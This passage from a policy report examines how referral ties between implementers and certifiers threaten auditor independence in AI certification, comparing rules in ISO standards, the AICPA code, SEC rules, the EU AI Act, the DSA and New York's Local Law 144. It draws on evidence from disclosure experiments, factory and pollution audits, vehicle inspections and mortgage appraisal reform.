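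The best-known case concerned Ernst & Young (EY), which audited the business software maker PeopleSoft and also installed PeopleSoft's software for other companies. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2004), EY earned about $425 million from installing the software between fiscal 1995 and 1999, roughly 250 times the almost $1.7 million it earned from auditing PeopleSoft between 1994 and 1999.

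A two-page list of guidelines that circulated among EY's consultants ruled out joint marketing, joint sales calls and shared logos with audit clients, and any announcement that EY was a client's "preferred" firm or "partner". It also barred making the price of one firm's services depend on the other's. EY never formally adopted the list, and the judge, Brenda Murray, found that much of the firm's conduct went against it. EY argued that it was merely PeopleSoft's customer, which would have qualified it for one of the rule's exceptions, but PeopleSoft had described an "Implementation Partnership".

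The SEC's order in *Ernst & Young LLP* barred the firm for six months from accepting new audit clients registered with the SEC. EY also had to give up $1.686 million in audit fees, pay interest and hire an independent consultant to review its policies. Accounting Today's *Calif. Board Sanctions Ernst & Young* reported that California's accountancy board separately sanctioned the firm. The fees were tiny compared with the installation income, so the suspension probably hurt more. In 2008 the SEC sanctioned EY again for producing a series of audio CDs with a man who sat on the boards of three of its audit clients.

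This is the closest thing to a sanction for a referral tie in any of these fields. EY profited when PeopleSoft sold more software, much as a certifier profits when an implementer finds more clients. But PeopleSoft was the audited company. If it had instead been an outside firm that sent audit clients to EY, paragraph (c)(3) would not have applied, and the SEC would have had to use its general standard of whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the auditor's impartiality. Like the SEC's rule against rating products on which an agency has advised, the ban covers ties with the assessed party, and it does not apply to AI certificates.

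### Europe and New York

The EU AI Act relies on notified bodies, private certifiers that national authorities designate to assess some high-risk AI systems. Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the system's provider, of the provider's competitors, and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk systems. It also may not do anything else that might conflict with its independent judgment, a ban that applies "in particular" to consultancy.

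The Act defines "operator" to include distributors, importers and companies that deploy the system. An integrator that resold a high-risk system would therefore be an operator, and a notified body that depended on its referrals could be in breach. A consultancy that only prepared the paperwork would not be an operator, and the Act does not mention referrals or commissions, so a notified body's tie with such a consultancy would fall under the Act's general wording.

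Article 31 has applied since 2 August 2025, but most of the work for notified bodies will come later. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 31 is in section 4, so the new dates don't affect it. Even after 2027, many stand-alone systems will not need a notified body, because their providers, such as those of hiring software, can assess their own products.

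The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit each year. Article 37 sets more precise limits on auditor independence than the AI Act does. The auditor must not have provided related non-audit services to the platform, or to a company legally connected with it, in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. The audit report must include a declaration of interests. The specific limits concern only the auditor's ties to the platform and its connected companies, so they don't cover a consultancy that only recommended the auditor.

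New York's rules under Local Law 144 bar anyone who has helped use, develop or distribute a hiring tool from auditing it. During the audit, the auditor also may not be employed by the employer or vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rules do not specify whether an auditor that gets most of its clients through one vendor's referrals has an indirect financial interest in that vendor. It probably does not, because the phrase normally refers to a stake in a company. If so, the vendor could recommend the same auditor to every employer that buys its software.

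### The ties compared

The table assumes that the implementer is a consultancy with no stake in the audited company. "Conditions" means the assessor can keep the tie if it manages or discloses the risk. "Not addressed" means no specific term covers the tie, although a general duty of independence might.

| Tie | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | AICPA code | SEC Rule 2-01 | EU AI Act, Art. 31 | Digital Services Act, Art. 37 | Local Law 144 |
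|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid referrals that bring much of the assessor's business | Conditions | Conditions | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Referral commission | Conditions | Conditions | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Co-marketing | Banned | Conditions | Not addressed | Banned if it promotes the AI system | Not addressed | Not addressed |
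| Exclusive partner network | Conditions | Conditions | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Bundled sale | Banned | Conditions | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Common ownership | Conditions | Conditions | Banned for listed services | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| One firm prepares and assesses | Banned | Conditions | Banned for listed services | Banned | Banned within 12 months | Banned if it helped develop, use or distribute the tool |

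The SEC's listed services include bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems. The bottom row has the most bans because rule-makers have mostly worried about assessors who check their own work. Only ISO and the AICPA address the more common case, in which an outside firm brings clients to the assessor.

### One contract under each rule

Suppose a certifier gets 60% of its clients from one compliance platform, which lists it as a "preferred partner" and takes no cash. The certifier in the earlier worked example, which got 120 of its 200 clients from one implementer, could be in this position.

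Under ISO's rules, the outcome depends on whether the platform is a consultancy. If it is, the "preferred partner" label would very likely breach the ban on linked marketing, and the certifier would have to get it removed. The two-year gap might also apply to the 120 clients. If the platform isn't a consultancy, the certifier can keep both the label and the referrals, as long as it records the risk and can show that the pressure does not affect its decisions.

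Banning the label would do little to change the certifier's incentives, because the certifier would still get 60% of its clients from the platform. The ban would also remove the only part of the arrangement that Hartwell's insurer could have seen on a website.

If the certifier were an accounting firm issuing SOC 2 reports, the AICPA's guidance would treat the concentration as a possible threat even without payment. The firm would have to assess the threat and might need safeguards. Without a referral fee, it would have no fee to disclose to Hartwell. If it paid the platform $500 per client, it would have to tell Hartwell, although the 60% might influence the auditor far more than the $500.

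The SEC's rule would apply only if the firm also audited the platform's accounts. In that case, the "preferred partner" listing would resemble the conduct in the PeopleSoft case, and the firm could lose its independence as the platform's auditor. Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act specifically prohibits the contract if the platform has no connection to the assessed system or its provider. Local Law 144 would not clearly prohibit the contract even if the platform sold the hiring tool.

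### Who enforces the rules?

ISO writes the standards, but accreditation bodies enforce them, and only for certifiers that seek accreditation. In NABCB's checklist, the certifier names the document that addresses each clause, and an assessor marks whether it complies. The checklist can show that a certifier has a procedure for referral risks, but not that it has ever turned down a profitable partner. UKAS's record before the Grenfell fire shows that visits to certifiers can also miss a great deal.

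The AICPA can discipline or expel its members, and state accountancy boards can suspend or revoke an accountant's licence. The staff guidance is less than eight months old, and there seem to be no public cases under it. There also seems to be no published case of an accreditation body punishing an ISO certifier for a referral tie alone. The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that such ties are harmless or rare, because accreditation bodies settle many breaches privately by asking for corrections, and a certifier that documents the risk may not have broken any rule.

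Under the AI Act, national authorities can restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation. Breaches of Article 31 can also bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These penalties are severe for a certifier, but authorities have had little chance to use them because most duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect.

The other two laws penalise the company that hired the auditor. The European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Digital Services Act, which gives the platform a strong reason to check its auditor's independence. New York's consumer protection department can seek at most $1,500 per violation from an employer under Local Law 144. Violations can add up daily, but the department has rarely found one, so an employer is unlikely to investigate its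 vendor's preferred auditor.

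## Do disclosure, separation and rotation protect independence?

Most existing rules are meant to protect independence without changing who hires the assessor. They require the assessor to disclose its interests, to stop selling other services to the companies it assesses, or to hand over to another assessor after a few years. An outside inspector may also check its work. Under these rules, Hartwell would still choose its own certifier, probably on its consultant's advice, and pay the bill.

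Nobody seems to have tested disclosure, separation or rotation on referral ties in AI certification. The evidence on them comes from laboratory games, financial audits, factory inspections and vehicle emissions tests.

### Disclosure can make advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, call disclosure the one constant in policies on conflicts of interest. Disclosure is cheap and lets everyone keep their existing arrangements. In theory, people who know about a conflict will trust the advice less, and advisers who know this will be more careful.

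Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure could do the opposite. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. Some of the 147 students guessed the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. The other students examined the jars closely and advised the guessers. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was too high. In one version, a note under the advice revealed that the adviser profited from high guesses.

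The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who were rewarded for accuracy suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Guessers discounted the advice by about $2.50 more when the conflict was disclosed, but the advice was $4 higher. Their guesses were off by $6.69 on average with disclosure, compared with $5.14 when the conflict was hidden.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more once the other person has been warned, both because they feel free to and because they expect that person to discount what they say.

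Coins are hard to value, and most people guessed too low, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them closer to the truth. The average guess with disclosure was $18.14, almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further off. A follow-up experiment with 261 people avoided this problem by using local house prices, which participants could judge better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed one $255,000.

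### When disclosure does less harm, or some good

Later experiments gave the person receiving the advice more power. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009), investors could keep their money out of the risky asset. Disclosure then no longer made the advice more biased, but bias fell markedly only when investors could also pay to have an adviser punished for bad advice. Punishment in the experiment was certain once an investor asked for it, which is rarely true of complaints about real advisers. Another experiment, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts*, found deceptive advice equally common with and without disclosure.

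Disclosure may weaken the restraint that a certifier's need for future clients places on its behaviour. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran an experiment with 72 people and jars of coins. Advisers earned 75 cents whenever a client chose them, plus 50 cents if the client then picked jar A. Clients rated their advisers, and other clients could see the average rating. Without disclosure, there was little sign that advisers favoured jar A. With disclosure, they did, in a way that clients found hard to detect. Each version had only 18 advisers, so the result needs repeating.

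Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that this happened because clients in that experiment could often tell afterwards that an adviser had lied. The advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and many gave figures outside it. Cain was defending earlier work, but Deck and Tracy's result fits the argument, because nobody can prove that an adviser misjudged a jar of coins on purpose. It would be just as hard to prove that an auditor who called Hartwell's risk assessment adequate believed otherwise.

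Professional norms may also affect whether disclosure reduces bias. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically reduced bias among financial and medical advisers, whose norms often call for putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that some of these experiments again involved obvious lies. The finding may also not apply to certifiers, because their client is Hartwell. Putting Hartwell first could mean going easy on it, so the certifiers' norm would have to put the insurer first.

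The most encouraging evidence for disclosure concerns conflicts that people can refuse. In the experiments in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, while the people they advised saw only a corner of it. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure backfired as before, and their advice averaged 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 without it. In the next experiment, with 101 pairs, advisers chose between earning $5 if the other person's guess was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. When the choice stayed secret, 63% took the conflicted deal, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the advice averaged 8 dots too high instead of 62, and 35% of the guesses were accurate instead of 14%.

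A third experiment, with 248 advisers, also tested voluntary disclosure. With no disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was voluntary. Voluntary disclosure probably worked because people in the game were told when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. But an insurer would learn nothing from an ISO certificate that didn't mention referrals, since certificates don't normally mention them.

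A certifier can refuse to pay commissions, so having to disclose them publicly might discourage it from paying any in the first place. But refusing the conflict cost the advisers in the second experiment only about $1.50 on average, while the certifier in the earlier worked example would have to risk 60% of its business. Once a certifier is that dependent, disclosure may not make it much stricter, and the jar experiments suggest that disclosure could even make it more lenient.

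Disclosure also has to reach the people who rely on the certificate, but the AICPA's rule on referral fees requires disclosure only to the client. Even an insurer that knew about the 60% would struggle to decide how much less to trust a certificate that shows only a pass. A large insurer, unlike a member of the public, could at least ask Hartwell to use a different certifier.

### Separating assessment from other services

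Cain notes that by 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing. Critics feared that an auditor would overlook bad accounts to protect a consulting contract with the same company. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to audit clients listed in the United States.

Research on whether non-audit services weakened audits is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that bought relatively more of these services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their profits. But *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between the fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might fail. *Auditor Independence,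 Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) found no consistent link between two of the services that Congress had restricted and companies later having to correct their accounts. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax work had to make fewer corrections.

These null results don't prove the services were harmless. An auditor who also does a company's taxes may learn things that improve the audit, and that improvement could hide harm to independence. The studies also measured fees the auditor was already earning, whereas an auditor may care more about fees it hopes to earn. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, found signs that before the Act, audits were weaker at companies that went on to buy more services from their auditor. The pattern largely disappeared after the Act.

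Of these incentives, the hope of future fees is most like a referral tie, because an implementer's influence over a certifier also comes from business it has yet to send. But in the accounting studies, the audited company would pay those fees, so a ban on selling to that company could remove the temptation.

In vehicle testing, the mix of services a firm sells matters as well as their number. Pierce and Toffel (2013), in *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*, analysed millions of emissions tests in a state that leaves them to private firms. They found that some combinations of services, and some ways of running the firm, made testers more resistant to the temptation to pass dirty cars. Later work by Toffel and others cites the study as evidence that testers are more lax when they have lucrative chances to sell customers something else. These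 findings are compatible, because different services can create opposing incentives, neither of which makes the test more accurate. A garage that hopes to keep a loyal customer has a reason to pass a car, but one that sells repairs can also profit from failing it.

Separation stops a certifier from judging its own work, but it regulates only what the certifier sells to Hartwell. The certifier in the worked example sold Hartwell only the audit, so separation would not have changed its incentives.

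Separation could even create referral ties. If a firm splits its consulting from its auditing, the consultants may keep sending clients to their former colleagues who do the audits. Putting the two businesses into separate companies changes little if they have the same owner, as the Indian rating agencies' advisory subsidiaries showed.

### Rotation, training and who pays

Rotation requires an auditor to leave a client after a set time. The new auditor has no friendship with the client to protect and may see problems the old one had stopped noticing. The old auditor may also be more careful, expecting a successor to look over the same files.

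Some of the best evidence comes from inspections of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. They recorded 4% fewer violations when the team included someone who had audited the factory before (6.2 instead of the average 6.5).

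Factories often improve between audits, which could also explain a lower count. Short and colleagues allowed for this by comparing audits of the same factory and adjusting for how many audits it had already had. The company mostly assigned auditors by language and availability, so it probably didn't send familiar auditors to the factories that were improving fastest. Still, nobody repeated the audits, so the study can't show how many violations each team missed.

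The study covers the rotation of individual auditors within one company. Changing the whole audit firm is more disruptive because the new firm has to learn the client's business from the start. Italy has long required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that newly appointed auditors in Italy worked more hours than usual in their first year, but the quality of the audited profits was still lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

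An ISO 42001 certificate also lasts three years. If AI certifiers faced a similar learning period and had to leave after one certificate, they might spend their whole term getting to know the client. AI systems change faster than most companies' accounts, so old knowledge of them may be less useful. Changing the individual auditor but keeping the firm would preserve more knowledge of the client.

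Neither kind of rotation removes the implementer from the choice of certifier. If Hartwell had to leave its certifier, it would probably ask its consultant to suggest another. If all 120 of the consultant's clients had to change certifiers every six years, the consultant would make an average of 20 new recommendations a year and could use each one to reward a lenient certifier. Most of those clients might have kept their certifiers without compulsory rotation, so rotation could make certifiers more dependent on the consultant's goodwill.

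The factory audits also show that payment matters. In the same study, auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or an intermediary paid than when the brand paid, a drop from 6.5 to 5.9. The brand is the relying party, as the insurer is in Hartwell's case. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, and the auditing company's managers said their choice did not depend on how well a factory was doing. The intermediaries find buyers for factories' goods, and the study groups them with the factories because their interests are similar. They are somewhat like an implementer that benefits when its client passes.

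Better training was associated with stricter audits. Teams recorded about 0.14 more violations for each extra course their most highly trained member had taken. By that estimate, four or five extra courses would offset the effect of having the factory pay, though the comparison is rough because auditors who take many courses may differ in other ways. Teams that included both men and women recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams, so the make-up of the team seems to matter about as much as who pays. Unannounced visits turned up slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

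Training could help AI certifiers, as it seems to help factory auditors, because people can't report problems they don't recognise. It would help less when an auditor recognises a problem but has a reason to play it down.

### Inspection and the threat of punishment

Inspection has an advantage over the other remedies because it can catch a verdict softened by pressure from any source, even if the inspector doesn't know that an implementer was involved.

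The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and can punish the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Some of these firms are in countries that refused to let the PCAOB in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that foreign auditors open to inspection warned more often that a company might fail, and more often reported serious weaknesses in companies' controls, than those that were not. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that kept the inspectors out may have differed in other ways, but the mere possibility of an inspection seems to have made auditors stricter.

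DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that audit firms also responded to criticism. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm became more likely to give a bad report to clients whose accounts contained errors. That is better than becoming harsher with everyone, as credit rating agencies seem to have done after the Dodd-Frank Act.

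A certifier with a strong referral tie needs more inspection than others. In the worked example, honesty paid if the chance of discovery was above 3.2%, or only 0.25% for a certifier with no implementer to offend. If an inspector re-examines one certificate in every 50 and spots a softened verdict 60% of the time, the chance of discovery is 1.2%. That is enough to keep the certifier without the tie honest, but much too low for the one with it. To deter the second certifier, the inspector would have to re-examine more than one certificate in 19.

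The size of the penalty matters just as much. The 3.2% figure is based on discovery costing the certifier $1 million. If it cost only $100,000, the chance of discovery would have to be above 32%. The Grenfell inquiry showed that accreditation bodies may visit too rarely and check too little to come near that. The experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat included repeat checks but changed other things at the same time, so it doesn't show how well repeat checks work alone.

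Chile's government gives private firms the right to inspect cars in a local market and can take it away if they cheat. Even with this severe penalty, existing firms passed a larger share of cars after the government let in a new competitor. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026), which uses more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles, finds that the chance of a car passing its overall inspection at these firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from about 90% to 95%, so the failure rate fell by about half.

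Pass rates started to rise at least six months before the new competitor opened. Barahona and colleagues think the existing firms were already building a reputation for easy passes. Drivers learn about such a reputation from their own tests or from other drivers, but an implementer with 120 clients could learn much faster which certifiers pass clients easily.

Air pollution rose by about 20% in the markets with a new competitor, which suggests that the extra passes were undeserved. The government had opened these markets mainly because the number of vehicles was growing, and more traffic could also have raised pollution. The researchers found no effect on road accidents.

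American studies have found much smaller effects. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) linked competition to more lenient testing in 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. But according to Barahona and colleagues, each extra competitor nearby raised the chance of passing by less than 0.1 percentage points. They attribute the difference to how much competition already existed. In Chile, the largest increase came when a firm got its first competitor, and later ones added little. The American markets were already crowded, so most of the increase in leniency may have happened before the studies began.

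If that is right, a strict certifier could come under pressure as soon as its clients have one easier alternative. Companies seeking ISO 42001 certification already have many accredited certifiers to choose from. It helps that some large customers care which certifier an AI supplier used, whereas almost nobody asks where a car passed its test.

Barahona and colleagues doubt that stricter enforcement would solve the problem in Chile. Enforcement is already intensive, and the government could hardly threaten anything worse than closing a firm. Inspectors also find it harder to spot cheating when every firm passes too many cars, because no firm's pass rate looks unusual. Accreditation bodies would have the same difficulty if they looked only for certifiers with suspiciously few failures. The researchers instead recommend a single tester in each market, or assigning each driver to a station,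 so that no firm can win customers by being lenient.

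## What happens when the interested party no longer chooses the assessor?

Barahona and colleagues' idea of assigning drivers to test stations has a precedent in the Indian state of Gujarat. For two years, a lottery decided which auditor would measure the pollution at 233 factories, while 240 others went on choosing and paying their own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared the two groups in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their experiment is the best available test of what assessors do when the audited company can neither pick nor dismiss them.

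### Safeguards on paper

In 1995, farmers sued the Gujarat state government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste and sewage into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring yearly outside audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured what it released into the water and air, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

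The court had anticipated conflicts of interest, so Gujarat's audit rules already included safeguards. An audit team needed four members with suitable degrees, had to renew its certification every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. Audit firms also had to rotate, auditing the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification, and the regulator could void their reports on other plants too.

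But the plants still chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Three visits and the laboratory tests for a typical textile plant should have cost about $800. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about $480 on average, and some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

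### What the experiment changed

The 473 plants, most of them textile factories, were around Ahmedabad and Surat in Gujarat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system, in which each plant had to use an auditor assigned by lottery. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool of research money, enough to pay for a proper audit and leave a small profit.

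Engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, also rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Their staff arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. If an auditor invented the readings on ten visits, there was an 89% chance that the colleges would recheck at least one of those visits.

In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

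Towards the end of that year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both systems.

### Invented readings and cleaner water

Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, and 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that range. They also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor protecting a client would have no reason to hide a very low reading, so many auditors had probably written down a safe-looking number without measuring anything.

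Across all the pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system reported about 84% of readings as within the limit, but the back-checks put the true share at about 56%. So about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end false reporting. For particles in smoke, auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

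Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, expresses this as a 28% fall. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine because the same plants had a history of violations.

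The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were the ones furthest above it. These plants had the most to fear from an honest audit because the regulator was most likely to act on it. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

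A related experiment tested inspecting the plants more often instead. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to 3ie, gives preliminary results. Increasing the regulator's inspections from two to four a year led to more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the audit reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They warn that these figures are far from definitive. The cost of cleaning up, for example, includes only the equipment that plants bought.

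### The same auditors behaved differently

The reform changed how individual firms reported, and did not only replace bad auditors with good ones. Nine of the 42 audit firms worked in both systems in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the lottery assigned it a plant than when a plant hired it. The difference across all firms was 15 points.

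A more demanding comparison measured how far each firm's readings differed from the back-checks. It also suggested that firms were more truthful under the reformed system, but it used far fewer readings and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

If the regulator had only expelled its worst auditors, the rest would still have had the same reasons to please their clients. Such incentives also make a certifier's general reputation a weaker guide than it seems. A certifier might examine Hartwell carefully if Hartwell had come on its own, and less carefully if an important consultant had referred it. An insurer that asked only whether the certifier was respectable would miss that difference.

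### Why the parts can't be separated

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected some of the changes to fail if introduced alone.

The formula from the earlier worked example compares the risk of discovery with the business an auditor might lose by reporting honestly. Assigning auditors by lottery reduces that loss to zero, because neither the client nor a referrer can take the business away. But a plant could still offer a bribe, and the auditor could still save money by skipping the visit. The researchers estimated that taking the measurements cost an auditor about $520 more per plant than skipping them. With a flat fee and no back-checks, an auditor could have kept that money.

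With back-checks alone, auditors would still have gained from a reputation for leniency because they needed plants to hire them again. Auditors might simply have kept a higher fee, or returned part of it to the client, if nothing else had changed.

The data offer some evidence about the separate parts of the reform. Pollution readings in the reformed system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy-based pay began, with no similar jump in the ordinary system. The researchers did not introduce this pay at random, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the jump. There was also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants in the ordinary system after a recent back-check at one of them.

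The bonuses alone can hardly explain the improvement. The most accurate auditors earned only $350 more per audit than the least accurate, less than the $520 they could save by inventing the readings. These are averages, and costs varied between plants, but it seems likely that auditors also feared losing future work, or that some had always wanted to do the job properly and could now afford to.

### What happened to the reform

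The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. Because a court had created the audits, the changes also needed its approval and did not take effect until January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed fee, whereas research funders paid in the experiment.

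J-PAL describes the regulator as having adopted the tested reforms, but 3ie describes only partial adoption. As of 2019, the regulator still had not introduced independent back-checks at the plants, and its officials examined the audit reports instead. That would do little to catch an auditor who invented a reading just below the limit, because the number would look acceptable on paper. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been the obstacle.

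Neither organisation reports how accurate the audits have been since 2015. We can't assume the experiment's results apply to these audits, because Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Duflo and colleagues also warned that the effects might weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes but had not adopted them by 2019. Neither state had a system of outside auditors to reform.

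In August 2025, India issued national Environment Audit Rules, which require a "random assignment method" for matching auditors to projects (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025, rule 13). Rule 12 bars auditors from accepting commissions from the audited company or any interested party, and from auditing projects whose environmental plans they prepared. It does not expressly bar auditors from paying commissions to consultants, the usual direction of a referral fee, but such a payment would be pointless if the auditor were chosen at random.

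The rules are less clear about how far the lottery extends. Rule 3 also lists audits that an auditor carries out "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project), so companies might keep choosing their auditors for some purposes. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, also criticises gaps in transparency and in the division of authority.

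The scheme has been slow to start. The National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* says that the council, a government body, was put in charge of it in March 2026. In a notice dated 26 May, the council said that application forms for auditors would be available soon. It is too early to look for results.

### Taking brokers away from appraisers

American mortgage lending is a closer parallel to referral ties, because an outside broker often influenced who valued a house. A broker earns money when a loan goes through, and a low valuation can stop the loan. Agarwal and colleagues found that valuations for refinancing were more inflated when a broker had arranged the loan.

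The Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which took effect on 1 May 2009, covered mortgages that lenders sold to the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, had threatened to sue both companies over allegedly fraudulent appraisals, according to HousingWire's *Revised appraisal code generates conflict*. Under the code, brokers could no longer choose the appraiser, and lenders could not let their loan sales staff choose one. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Guide to the New Appraisal Code* (2009) adds that the code prohibited lenders, and anyone acting for them, from influencing an appraisal through payment, intimidation or any other pressure.

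One clause in FHFA's *Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (2008), the version published by the two companies' regulator, addressed the practice of quietly punishing honest appraisers by no longer using them. Nobody could remove an appraiser from an approved list without prompt written notice and evidence of a substantive reason, such as poor work. A consultancy has no such duty when it stops recommending a certifier.

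Ding and Nakamura's *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct on Appraisal and Mortgage Outcomes* used data on rejected mortgage applications as well as approved ones. This matters because a low valuation can get an application rejected, so data on approved loans alone would miss many low valuations. The study found that the code made inflated valuations less likely, although valuations remained too high on average. Low appraisals, those below the agreed purchase price, became significantly more common, and mortgages became harder to get.

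A low appraisal may be correct because the buyer agreed to pay too much, but some appraisers may also have become overcautious. Shi and Zhang (2015), in *Appraisal inflation*, offer some evidence that the change was useful. They compared refinancing loans that the code covered with loans it didn't, and found that the covered loans made after May 2009 defaulted less often. More honest valuations may explain this, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might also have become more careful in other ways.

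Valuations may have stayed too high partly because, under the code, the lender or a company it hired still chose the appraiser, and the lender still wanted to make the loan. Keeping the sales staff out of the choice weakened the influence of that interest but didn't remove it.

*Survey shows HVCC affecting housing* (Shindle, 2009) describes a survey by the national association of estate agents a few months after the code began. About 76% of respondents reported longer waits for appraisals, and agents also reported higher costs, lost sales and uneven quality. Estate agents are usually paid only when a sale goes through, so they had reason to dislike any rule that slowed sales or lowered valuations. Still, reorganising a whole trade in a few months could plausibly have caused longer waits.

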